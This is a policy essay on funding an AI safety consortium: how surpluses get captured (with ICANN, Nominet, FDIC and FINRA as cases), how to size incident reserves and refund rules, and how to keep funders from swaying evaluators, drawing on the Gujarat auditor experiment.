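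In a simplified version, two groups share a fund that earns 10% a year. Either group can withdraw money and invest it privately at 4%. A group will leave money in the fund only if its return there, after the other group's withdrawals, is at least 4%. In equilibrium, each group withdraws 6% of the fund a year, because the 10% return minus the other group's 6% leaves 4%. Together they withdraw 12%, so the fund shrinks by 2% a year.

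Now suppose the fund's return rises by two percentage points, to 12%. Each group then withdraws 8%, so total withdrawals rise by four points, to 16%, and the fund shrinks by 4% a year.

With six groups, the effect is much weaker, and total withdrawals rise only from 7.2% to 9.6%. Lane and Tornell likewise find that growth is faster when power is less concentrated. The common-pool model implies instead that more claimants make things worse, so it's unclear from theory how many members a consortium should have. In an earlier paper, Tornell and Lane find that the voracity effect doesn't arise when a single authority controls the budget. Lane and Tornell (1996), in *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect*, add that the groups must be willing enough to shift their spending between years.

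The model is a poor fit for a consortium with a treasurer, an auditor and a written budget, because members can't withdraw money at will. It would fit better if the board routinely approved every member's proposal. More commonly, claims outgrow a windfall because the consortium uses it to start something permanent. If it spends a one-time surplus of $20 million to hire 50 people at $400,000 each, it needs another $20 million the following year to keep them.

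### What rivals spend to win the money

Claimants also use up resources competing for a surplus. In the standard model, from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on the contest.

Suppose six firms compete this way for $30 million. Each spends about $4.17 million, because at that point another dollar of effort raises its expected prize by one dollar. Each firm wins $5 million on average, so its net gain is only about $0.83 million. Together they spend $25 million to win $30 million. They would spend less if independent reviewers judged the proposals on merit and largely ignored lobbying. Some of the effort is useful, since writing a proposal can improve the project.

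The spending is easy to miss because most of it is the applicants' own staff time. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, received 247 applications for up to $10 million in its first round of grants, which opened in 2024, and 23 succeeded (ICANN, 2024). If an average application cost $20,000 in staff time, the applicants spent nearly $5 million between them.

### Four ways to capture a surplus

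People can usually capture a surplus without outright theft. Each of the four common routes can look like ordinary spending, and each has an innocent explanation that a reader of the accounts should consider first.

| Route | Example | Sign in the accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members steer projects towards their own products | The consortium pays for a test that runs only on one member's cloud service | More spending on work that one member uses, or on purchases from members | That member has the riskiest model |
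| Staff numbers, pay and overhead grow | Managers hire deputies and move to a better office | Cost per completed evaluation rises, and the share of spending on programmes falls | Tests have become longer, or AI companies have bid up salaries |
| Regular grantees become entitled | A laboratory's grant renews each year without competition | The same names recur, with larger sums and no new results | Few organisations can do the work |
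| The purpose widens | The consortium starts to lobby or run conferences | New headings grow faster than testing and response | A new risk has appeared |

Saving a surplus isn't capture if the money has a stated purpose and a target size. A consortium that expects two incidents a year, for example, needs enough cash for a year with four. Capture starts when the savings pass the target and managers raise the target to match.

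Growth in spending can be justified. If spending doubles from $50 million to $100 million while the number of models tested goes from 12 to 24, the cost per model stays at about $4.2 million. If the consortium tests only 15 models with the $100 million, the cost per model rises to $6.7 million, and the managers should be able to explain why. They may have a good reason, such as tests that last a week instead of a day.

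### Managers with spare cash

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) is the classic account of the part managers play in capturing a surplus. When a company has more cash than good projects, shareholders would rather have the cash, but managers have a reason to spend it on growth because running a bigger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

Evidence from companies is mixed. Core and colleagues cite one study of eleven firms that won large legal settlements and then overspent on investments and acquisitions. They also cite a much larger study that found only modest extra spending by firms with a lot of cash.

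Surpluses could be captured more easily at non-profits, since they have no shareholders to demand the money. Core and colleagues tested this on 41,752 annual tax returns that 8,727 American charities filed between 1992 and 2001. They used each charity's size, revenue volatility, access to loans, state and industry to predict how large an endowment it should need. They counted anything above the prediction as excess and compared the quarter of charities with the most excess to the rest.

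The charities with the most excess spent a smaller share of their money on programmes, by 1.77 percentage points, and paid their chief executives about 8% more. Most of them didn't spend the excess at all. Of the charities that entered the top quarter, 62% were still there five years later, compared with 39% in a similar study of companies. Where the excess was temporary, investment and programme spending grew faster, as you would expect if an organisation were saving up for something.

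Calabrese and Gupta (2019) considerably weaken these findings in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*. Using the original method, they also found that excess endowments went with higher pay. But when they changed the statistical model to fit the theory better, excess endowments went with lower pay, a higher share of spending on programmes and faster growth in programmes. The definition of excess is the weak point, because the original model explains only about 24% of the variation in endowments. A charity with a good reason to save that the model doesn't include would count as having too much.

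Even if the original estimates are right, the effects are small. On a budget of $50 million, 1.77 percentage points is about $0.9 million a year. Leaving money unused for five years could easily do more harm by delaying tests it could have paid for. The charities in the study are also only loosely comparable to a safety consortium, because more than half worked in health or education and the sample excluded grant-making foundations.

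### How a bigger budget hides waste

Local government in Brazil provides better evidence on cause and effect. The federal government gives each municipality a sum that jumps at fixed population thresholds, so a town slightly above a threshold gets noticeably more than a similar town slightly below it. The federal government also audits the books of municipalities chosen by lottery.

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, combined the two in a study of 1,202 audited municipalities with fewer than 50,940 inhabitants. They estimate that 10% more in federal transfers raised the share of municipalities with any irregularity by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 79%. The share with severe violations, such as fraud or rigged bidding, rose by 7.3 points from an average of 46%. With the extra money, the share of challengers with a college degree also fell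 by 2.7 points, and sitting mayors became more likely to win re-election. The final version, in the *American Economic Review* (2013), has the same main findings on corruption and candidates' education.

Their explanation is that voters see the services a town provides but not how much the mayor takes, and can't easily tell theft from incompetence. If a mayor takes $1 million from a $20 million budget, services shrink by 5%. If the budget is $100 million, they shrink by 1%, and few voters notice. The audits support this, as voters seemed to punish exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold, where the mayor had more money to spend.

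Brollo and colleagues cite Litschig's finding that larger transfers also increased school spending and literacy in the 1980s. The irregularities involved, on average, only about 5% of the money that the auditors examined.

The Brazilian percentages don't apply to a consortium, because most surplus capture there would be legal and its managers don't face voters. But the explanation for them might still apply. Outsiders can see whether a consortium publishes evaluations, but few know how many evaluations $50 million should buy. As the budget grows, managers can waste more of it and still produce a respectable-looking list of reports.

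### Nominet's members remove their directors

Nominet is a non-profit that runs the .uk domain, and the businesses that register .uk names are among its members. It collects a small fee for each name. In *Nominet EGM, March 2021*, a post on his personal blog, Leonhardt (2021) argues that this was always going to produce a surplus. His argument is plausible, because much of the cost of running a registry doesn't rise with the number of names. A rate-first levy produces a surplus in the same way when its income grows faster than the work it funds.

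Nominet expanded into security, radio spectrum and other fields. According to Domain Name Wire's *Vote to shakeup Nominet passes* (2021), a group of members thought it had strayed too far from its original job and called a vote to remove five directors. The chief executive, one of the five, resigned before the meeting. Civica Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2021) records that on 22 March 2021 the members removed the other four, including the chair, by 52.74% to 47.26% on a turnout of 53.5%.

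The vote was close, so it is hard to call this a clear case of capture. Beforehand, chair Mark Wood warned that Nominet would lose its most experienced leaders, according to Fudzilla's *Nominet preparing for a shake up* (2021). Security work is also not obviously outside the purpose of an organisation that keeps part of the internet running. Members may simply have wanted lower fees.

The voting rules also mattered. According to *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote* (Murphy, 2021), members get votes based on how many domains they manage, up to 3% of the total, and a few larger registrars seem to have decided the outcome. Nominet then promised to change its strategy. But two of the directors who lost their board seats kept their executive posts, so removing a board doesn't necessarily remove the people who spend the money.

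AI developers could copy the Nominet members' right to call a vote on removing directors, but it would work differently among three or six firms. Nominet had 2,564 eligible voters, and most had no say in the spending. In a small consortium, the firms voting to remove the directors would be the same ones that appointed them.

### ICANN's auction money

ICANN received a much larger windfall. Starting in 2012, it took applications for new web address endings, and it held an auction when rival applicants couldn't settle who would get one. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* puts the proceeds at about $225 million from 16 auctions. The .web auction alone raised $135 million. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN close to becoming $200 million gift-giver*, ICANN had always said it would keep the money separate from its regular funds and eventually give it to worthy causes, but it had only a very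 vague idea which ones.

In October 2018, while a working group was still discussing those causes, ICANN's board moved $36 million of the proceeds into ICANN's own reserve. According to ICANN's *Reserve Fund Replenishment Strategy* (2018), the reserve held about $70 million, $68 million short of its minimum target of 12 months' operating expenses. The remaining $32 million of the shortfall was to come from ICANN's operating budget over seven to eight years. The transfer took about a third of the $104 million in proceeds that ICANN held at the time, excluding the .web money.

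The working group's co-chair learned of the resolution only the day before the vote, according to Mann's email *IMPORTANT* (2018). Domain Name Wire objected that the auction money was never meant to go back to ICANN.

The reserve had shrunk partly because of ICANN's own growth. Ron da Silva, who presented the resolution, told the meeting that ICANN had made a large withdrawal to pay for "the transition", the end of the US government's oversight of the domain name system. He added that both its funding and its expenses had risen significantly beforehand. Domain Incite blames staff growth and bad forecasts of demand for the new names. Some of the auction money therefore went towards covering a shortfall caused by earlier spending.

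The board had a respectable case for the transfer. It had set a target for the reserve after a public consultation, and an adequate reserve makes ICANN more financially stable. In a second consultation, all but one of the comments ruled out higher fees, though the people who pay those fees would naturally prefer that a windfall cover the gap. The transfer was probably prudent saving, but it used money that ICANN had raised for something else, which makes it a borderline case of capture.

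In 2024 the board also set aside up to $5 million of the auction proceeds to help applicants from less wealthy organisations in the next round of new domain endings. It approved another $4.9 million in 2026, according to *Next Round Applicant Support Program* (Sinha, 2026). In a later letter, Sinha reports that two advisory committees then asked for even larger discounts, and that the board consulted on those too. This may be a good cause, but without the auction money ICANN would have had to find the funds in application fees or its own budget.

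Most of the money is still unspent. By February 2026, ICANN had paid out $4.7 million of its first $10 million in grants, had no date for a second round and had no plans to publish the grantees' reports in full (ICANN, 2026). *ICANN Grant Program Completes First Interim Reporting Period* (Robinson, 2026) does point readers to a summary. According to ICANN's quarterly accounts, the auction fund grew from $236 million in June 2025 to $241 million in March 2026 because its investments earned more than the grant programme spent. The fund could now pay for 24 rounds of $10 million each.

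The delay partly reflects caution about capture. Domain Incite reported that one group in the discussions wanted to keep ICANN as far as possible from running the grants, to avoid the appearance of self-dealing. The leading plan instead gave the job to a new ICANN department, which might employ up to 20 people, and had an independent panel choose the projects. An AI consortium could avoid much of this argument by deciding how to use a surplus before it has one.

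### How far this applies to AI developers

Nobody has documented a captured surplus among AI developers, whose joint funds are currently too small to leave much to capture. Some of the other conditions for capture do exist. Employees of the member firms run the Forum's board. Outsiders can't see its reserves and have little idea what a good evaluation should cost.

Funding is growing faster at independent evaluators such as METR. The common-pool model doesn't fit METR, which has no members to trade votes over projects. The risk is closer to the one Jensen described, that managers find uses for money because they have it. There is no sign of this so far, and donors gave the money for fairly specific work, the amount of which is growing.

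An evaluator that receives a lot of money at once will look over-funded for a while, because hiring qualified people takes time. Higher pay wouldn't be strong evidence of capture either, because evaluators often compete with AI companies for staff. It would be more worrying if, two or three years later, METR had twice the money but wasn't testing more models or testing them more thoroughly.

The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could fit the models more closely. It would have a few powerful members, each with products to protect, and its income might grow faster than its workload if the founders choose dues that rise with revenue. They haven't published a dues formula, so this is speculation.

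Rivalry would give some protection. Google would have good reason to object if OpenAI asked the authority to pay for a tool that mainly improves OpenAI's products, so the developers may be less willing than legislators to approve one another's projects. But that protection fails when the members want the same thing. All three might gain from lighter regulation, or from rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet, and none would have a reason to object if surplus safety money went to lobbying for either.

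## Set rules for reserves, refunds and spending growth

The founding agreement should set how much money the consortium may hold and what happens to any excess. Members should decide how large the incident reserve will be before writing any refund rule, because they can't identify a surplus until they know how much the consortium needs to keep.

### How much to hold for incidents

The $50 million budget covers two incidents a year at $5 million each. If incidents happen independently at that average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k incidents in a year is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!. The probability that a given sum would be enough is the total of these chances for every number of incidents it could cover.

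| Incidents the consortium can pay for | Cost | Share of years in which that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | 67.7% |
| 3 | $15 million | 85.7% |
| 4 | $20 million | 94.7% |
| 5 | $25 million | 98.3% |

Money for four incidents would cover slightly less than 95% of years, so the consortium needs enough for five, or $25 million. The yearly budget provides $10 million, so the reserve needs to hold the other $15 million.

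One bad year can empty that reserve. If members never refill it and only carry forward unspent incident money, the chance of running short within two years is nearly 6%, compared with 1.7% in a single year. The founding agreement should set a deadline for refilling the reserve, perhaps twelve months.

### Clusters and very large incidents

Real incidents may come in clusters, because one flaw in software that several firms use could cause incidents at all of them in the same week. The table keeps the average at two incidents a year but changes how they arrive. In the last row they arrive independently, but one in ten costs $50 million instead of $5 million.

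| Pattern | Expected yearly cost | Money needed to cover 95% of years | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Always in pairs | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Always in groups of four | $10 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| One in ten costs $50 million | $19 million | $65 million | $46 million |

Clusters raise the required reserve by a manageable amount, but rare large incidents triple it. At least one $50 million incident would occur in about 18% of years. Holding $46 million in cash for those years would leave nearly a whole year's budget unused in most others, which would attract the claims that lead to surplus capture.

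The rate of two a year is a guess, and past incidents are a poor guide when models change quickly. If developers release more capable agents and the true rate rises to four, money for five incidents would fall short in 21% of years. Members could easily miss the change, because even at the higher rate there is a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents in a year.

The number of American bank failures changed much more sharply. No insured bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and three failed in 2007. Then 25 failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010, according to *Deposit Insurance* by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an insured bank fails. A forecast based on 2005 and 2006 would have missed this rise.

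A consortium would do better to re-estimate the rate whenever members release much more capable models, using near misses and the number of agents in use as well as past incidents. It should also check the reserve against a few specific scenarios, such as one flaw that affects all members at once.

### An upper limit that was too low

Banks pay premiums into the FDIC's insurance fund, and the FDIC measures the fund as a percentage of the deposits it insures. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks as long as the fund was at least 1.25% of insured deposits. At any given time, at least 90% of insured institutions paid nothing, although the industry was prosperous enough to pay premiums. Insured deposits grew faster than the fund, and the ratio fell from 1.33% to 1.21%.

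A new law in 2006 let the FDIC charge every bank again, but required it to refund half of any balance between 1.35% and 1.5% of insured deposits and everything above 1.5%. The fund never reached 1.35% under those rules, so the FDIC paid no refunds. The law also gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the insurance funds in the 1990s. The credits and the growth in deposits held the ratio down to 1.22% at the end of 2007, just before the crisis.

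The fund then fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC still had cash, but the balance was negative because it included the expected cost of future failures. The FDIC raised its premiums and imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion, in a quarter when the industry lost $3.7 billion. When that failed to keep the fund positive, the FDIC collected $45.7 billion by making banks pay their premiums through 2012 in advance. This brought in cash without immediately reducing the banks' reported earnings. The FDIC later refunded an unused $5.7 billion, according to American Banker's *Banks Have the FDIC's Back in Times of Need*.

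In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial law, removed the upper limit on the fund, raised its minimum target from 1.15% to 1.35% and gave the FDIC control over dividends. The FDIC suspended dividends indefinitely and adopted premium rates that fall in steps as the fund grows. It also set a long-term target of 2%, because a simulation of 1950 to 2010 showed that, with steady premiums, the fund would have had to exceed 2% before each of two banking crises to stay positive.

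At the level of deposits in March 2008, the 2% target would have meant a fund of about $89 billion, enough to absorb the $74 billion fall. The old target of 1.25% would have meant about $55 billion. Charging every bank from 1996 to 2006 would have helped, but the fund would still have been too small if it had stopped growing at the old target.

An AI consortium would be in a weaker position than the FDIC, which can borrow from the US Treasury and compel banks to pay. If the consortium stops collecting dues in good years, it may struggle to get members to start paying again, so it should lower dues in steps. It can also learn from the FDIC's reserve target, which stayed at 1.25% for almost twenty years.

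### Rules that limit spending

Limits on the reserve don't restrain spending, because managers can stay below an upper limit by spending more. The consortium needs several rules, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Rule | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on the reserve | Members refill the reserve by a deadline | The bill arrives after a crisis, when members can least afford it |
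| Upper limit on the reserve | Members get back anything above the limit | The limit is too low, or managers keep raising it |
| Credits against next year's dues | Members pay less cash the following year | Income drops in a year when costs jump |
| Cash refunds | The consortium pays members directly | Members may refuse to return the money later, and tax law may forbid the payment |
| Limit on yearly spending growth | A larger increase needs a special vote | The limit blocks necessary tests, or managers treat it as a target |
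| Zero-based review | Each programme has to justify its whole budget, including last year's amount | Reviews take up staff time and become a formality |
| Expiry dates | A programme ends unless members renew it | Members renew everything, or good staff leave as the date approaches |
| Separate accounts for evaluation and incidents | Money raised for one can't pay for growth in the other | One account runs short while the other has money to spare |

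A fixed percentage limit on spending growth would be harmful while the amount of testing is rising fast. In the example with members A, B and C, the work costs $112.5 million in the third year. If spending started at $50 million and could grow by only 25% a year, the consortium would have $78 million that year. Tying the limit to the workload makes more sense. If the number of models due for testing rises by 20%, the computing budget could rise by 20% without a special vote. A larger increase would need the double majority of firms and money.

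Zero-based review is slow, so the consortium could review a third of its programmes each year. Expiry dates work well for test suites, because a test stops being informative once nearly every model passes it. They suit a standing response team less well, because experienced responders will leave rather than wait to find out whether their jobs will continue.

### FINRA's reserve has no ceiling

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Demis Hassabis proposed as a model for AI, had a reserve portfolio worth $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Most of the original money came from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) sets a target of "at least one year of expenditures", but no maximum. The portfolio would cover about 19 months of spending at the $1.46 billion planned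 for 2026.

For some years FINRA deliberately ran losses to shrink its reserve. It lost $22.2 million in 2023, according to its *2024 Annual Financial Report* (2025). In November 2024 it warned that the reserve would fall below one year's costs by 2027 and announced higher fees, most of them starting in 2026 or later. The forecast appears in the *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA.

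But FINRA's largest fees depend partly on brokers' revenue and trading volume, and both rose more than it expected. FINRA made $99.6 million in 2024 and $252.8 million in 2025, though investment returns accounted for most of the 2025 figure. It refunded $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees, and still budgeted to add $165 million to the reserve in 2026. Some of the higher fees took effect on 1 January 2026, about two months before members received the $100 million.

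FINRA had reasonable grounds for each of these decisions, but together they meant it raised fees while returning money. A consortium could avoid this by letting each planned fee increase take effect only if the reserve is below its upper limit at the time.

A limit on spending growth also needs a stated time period. FINRA reports that its operating expenses grew by an average of 2.5% a year over 15 years, counting a planned cut in 2026. It also reports that they rose from $989 million in 2021 to $1,341 million in 2025, or 36% in four years. A limit on the long-term average alone would have allowed that increase.

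FINRA also accounts separately for the fines it collects from brokers. Its operating budget assumes no income from fines, and the board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money, so staff have less reason to punish brokers to raise revenue. But the permitted uses include technology and training that FINRA might buy anyway. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines imposed that year and $84.9 million in qualifying spending. A separate account does little to restrain total spending if it can pay for ordinary purchases and free up other funds. A consortium's incident account should therefore cover only costs that members have listed in advance, such as forensic work and outside investigators.

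### The dispute over $35,000

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) took over the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The merger plan offered each NASD member a one-time payment of $35,000, or about $175 million in total. It also replaced equal votes with votes that depended on a firm's size.

NASD told members a larger payment "is not possible". It said the money could come only from the merger's expected savings, and that paying more could endanger its tax exemption. Cuneo Gilbert & LaDuca and Greenfield & Goodman (2007), representing two firms that opposed the plan, argued that members were giving up equity worth as much as $300,000 or more each.

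Two months after members approved the plan, NASD received a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, that gave a range of permissible payments. The amounts were blacked out in the public version, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge says he will rule this month on lawsuit*. One member, Standard Investment Chartered, sued NASD, accusing it of misleading members.

In 2011 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because regulators like NASD are immune from such suits when they carry out regulatory work (FindLaw, *Standard Investment Chartered, Inc. v. National Association of Securities Dealers*). The court didn't decide whether NASD could have paid more, and members never got an answer because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (InvestmentNews, *Justices toss suit against Finra*).

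An AI consortium could face the same question if it merged with another body or became a regulator, though it is unlikely to have Nasdaq shares to sell. The founding agreement should specify what happens to the reserve in either case, because this is much easier to settle while the reserve is nearly empty.

### What US tax law lets members take back

US tax law bars trade associations and charities from distributing their net earnings to insiders. For example, a trade association that gives its members financial aid and welfare services doesn't qualify for tax exemption, according to the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 67-251* (1967).

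A trade association can return a member's own dues, though. In a 1938 case about the King County Insurance Association, a federal tax tribunal accepted cash payments to members that did no more than reduce the dues they had paid. FINRA's rebates work similarly, and FINRA describes them as consistent with its non-profit status. The safest approach is to pay refunds in proportion to each member's past dues and never return more than the member paid.

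Refunding money that members did not pay in is a bigger problem. In 2012 the IRS ruled that an association could use money from a state fund to buy pensions and health benefits for its members, but it later said that the ruling no longer represented its position. A consortium should therefore keep philanthropists' gifts, government grants and investment gains out of any refund to members.

A charity can't pay a surplus to its donors as a rebate, because it has to keep its assets for charitable purposes even when it closes. It can ask for smaller contributions the following year, and it can return an unspent grant if the grant agreement requires it. If AI developers want refunds, they should pay their dues to a trade association and put any philanthropic money in a separate charity. A tax lawyer should approve the refund rules before the consortium collects any money, since it could lose its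 tax exemption over a mistake.

### How to handle a $112.5 million surplus

In the example, the 0.05% levy gave A, B and C a budget of $112.5 million after three years. Suppose their agreement lets the consortium hold one reserve of up to $30 million for incidents and another of up to three months' spending on all other work. If incidents still take a fifth of the budget, they cost $22.5 million in the third year and the other work costs $90 million, so the second reserve can hold up to $22.5 million. At 4.5 incidents a year, the $30 million reserve would be enough in 95% of years, even if incidents came in pairs.

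The consortium therefore keeps $52.5 million and owes members $60 million. It divides the refund in proportion to the dues they paid, so A gets $36 million, B gets $18 million and C gets $6 million. Revenue halves in the fourth year and the work costs $168.75 million, so the timing of the refunds matters a great deal.

| How the consortium handles the $60 million | Cash from members in year four | Money left after the year's work |
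|---|---|---|
| Keeps the levy and gives all the credits at once | $40 million | −$16.25 million |
| Keeps the levy and suspends the credits | $100 million | $43.75 million |
| Bills members for the full budget, less the credits | $108.75 million | $52.5 million |

If the consortium keeps the levy and gives the credits immediately, it spends both reserves and still can't pay for all the work. Suspending the credits prevents this, so the agreement should allow it whenever expected income falls below expected costs. Members would need a fixed date for reviewing the suspension, or they might reasonably suspect that the managers never intend to return the money.

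Billing for the budget works best. The net bill is about 0.054% of the members' combined revenue, below the 0.06% ceiling suggested earlier, and both reserves stay intact. After a $60 million cash refund at the end of year three, the consortium would have to collect the full cost of the work from firms whose sales had just halved, even though the refund would be worth as much to members on paper as the credits.

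### Money that members pay only after an incident

A consortium can use callable commitments, which are binding promises to pay if a defined event occurs, instead of keeping all its incident money in the bank. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills when a shipowner's insurance isn't enough. For major spills, they have long collected money in a similar way from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year.

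The oil funds keep some money ready for smaller claims. For a major spill, they open a separate account and charge companies according to the oil each received in the year before the accident, so a company can't escape the charge by importing less oil after the spill. When all the claims are settled, the funds return any money left to the companies that paid. But the funds rely on member governments to report how much oil each company received, and some governments report late or not at all.

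The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs payments to the public after an accident at an American nuclear plant. Operators buy ordinary liability insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, even if its own plants had no accident. At the rates set in 2023, operators could owe up to about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million due in one year. Across roughly 95 reactors, these commitments total about $15 billion, far more than operators would want to set aside in advance.

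Collecting the full amount at the yearly maximum would take more than six years. That may be acceptable for long compensation cases, but it wouldn't help an AI response team that needs forensic specialists within days. The regulator requires operators to prove each year that they could pay, but nobody has ever had to call on their promises, so it isn't certain how smoothly payment would go.

The callable layer also shows how an expiry date can give legislators an occasion to change who pays. The original act relied heavily on a government guarantee and had a time limit. When Congress renewed the act in 1975, it added the operators' promises, which gradually replaced most of the guarantee.

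Oil importers and nuclear operators have to pay by law. An AI consortium would have only a contract to enforce payment, so it would need stronger financial security from its members.

### Which combination suits which work

A standing reserve and callable commitments have nearly opposite weaknesses.

| | Standing reserve | Callable commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The response team can spend the same day | Members may need weeks to pay, or longer if they dispute the call |
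| Temptation | Members, staff and grantees can all find uses for idle cash | There is no cash to spend until an incident |
| Risk of non-payment | None for money already collected | A member may be unable or unwilling to pay when called |

Incident response needs both a cash reserve and promised contributions. If one incident in ten costs $50 million, the consortium needs $65 million to cover its costs in 95% of years. The yearly budget supplies $10 million, and a standing reserve could supply $15 million. Members could promise the remaining $40 million, with A liable for $24 million, B for $12 million and C for $4 million. The cash would pay for the first weeks of work while the consortium collects the rest. If large incidents proved this common, members would still have to raise the yearly incident budget, because costs would average $19 million a year.

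Non-payment is a serious risk with only three members. If A refuses, the call brings in $16 million instead of $40 million. A is also more likely to refuse after an incident of its own, when it may be losing customers and facing lawsuits. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the member doesn't, would largely remove this risk. If banks charged 1%, covering the full $40 million would cost $400,000 a year.

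The agreement should also make it hard to argue about whether members owe the money. An independent accountant could certify that incident costs have passed $25 million. Members would then have ten days to pay and could dispute the bill afterwards. As in the oil funds, each member's share should be based on the year before the incident, so that leaving the consortium doesn't cancel the debt.

Callable commitments are of little use for evaluation, because its costs are fairly predictable and a shortage usually builds up over months, with no single event to trigger a call. Budget-first dues, commitments made three years ahead and a reserve worth three months' spending should be enough, along with credits for any surplus and expiry dates for old test suites. If an incident forces evaluators to retest models urgently, the incident account should pay for the extra work so that the planned tests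 can continue.

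## Stop the funders from steering the evaluators

Even a consortium with fair dues and a sensible reserve can pay for untrustworthy evaluations. An evaluator depends on developers for money, access to their models and future work, so it has reason to soften its findings. Without lying, it can skip an awkward test, play down a failure, or agree to publish only after the model's release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the big laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

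In the $50 million budget, staff and computing for evaluation cost $25 million for 12 models, or roughly $2 million per model. If A hires its own evaluator for its four models, the evaluator earns about $8 million a year from A. If a harsh report makes A 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, publishing it reduces the evaluator's expected income by about $2.4 million a year. Pooling the money reduces this dependence on any one firm but can make the evaluator dependent on all of them.

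If the consortium hires one evaluator for all 12 models, A can't dismiss it alone, but the members can dismiss it together. The evaluator then has $24 million at stake, so a report that raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points has the same expected cost of $2.4 million. Rivals will seldom agree to punish an evaluator for embarrassing one of them, since the others may welcome the criticism. They are more likely to agree if it criticises something they all do, such as releasing models before testing is complete.

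### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors become more honest when their incentives change comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state regulator has required a yearly audit from plants that are likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

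Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
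- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the average cost of an audit and a small margin.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

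Plants in the control group kept the old system and paid their auditors 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take the required measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up readings. The auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineering colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also put 73% of these plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

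Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the repeat measurements. The treatment cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false reports of compliance by roughly 80%. Some misreporting continued in the treatment group, where auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

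Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They too reported higher pollution at plants where the central pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme.

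Every plant in the treatment group got all four parts of the package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, plants could undermine the higher fee with side payments. Repeat measurements alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

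A consortium that copies only the central pool therefore can't expect the same results. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, which resembles two of the four parts of the Gujarat experiment. The researchers there also raised the pool's money themselves, so they didn't test what happens when the audited firms supply the money and can later refuse to add more.

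### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Each part of their treatment has a rough counterpart in AI, but all would be harder to carry out.

| In Gujarat | For an AI consortium | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment among dozens of audit firms | Draw the evaluator from an approved list | Few organisations can test the most capable models |
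| Fixed fee that covers the cost | Set a fee for each model before the draw | The amount of work varies more between models |
| Unannounced repeats of 20% of measurements | Have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests | The developer has to grant access to unreleased models, so it knows about the visit |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Pay more for results that match the repeats | Two honest tests of the same model can differ |

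Random assignment can work even with a short list of evaluators. If only three qualify, a developer can guess which one it will get, but an evaluator still can't win more work by being lenient. Random assignment is less useful if each evaluator has a different specialism, because only one may be able to do a particular test.

Repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $1.8 million to the $9 million computing bill. Even honest evaluators would sometimes get different results by chance. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of ten, and two evaluators each make ten attempts. Each has a 65% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so there is a 45% chance that only one of them sees it. A single disagreement therefore doesn't mean that either evaluator cheated, but the consortium should investigate if one evaluator's results are consistently milder across hundreds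 of tasks.

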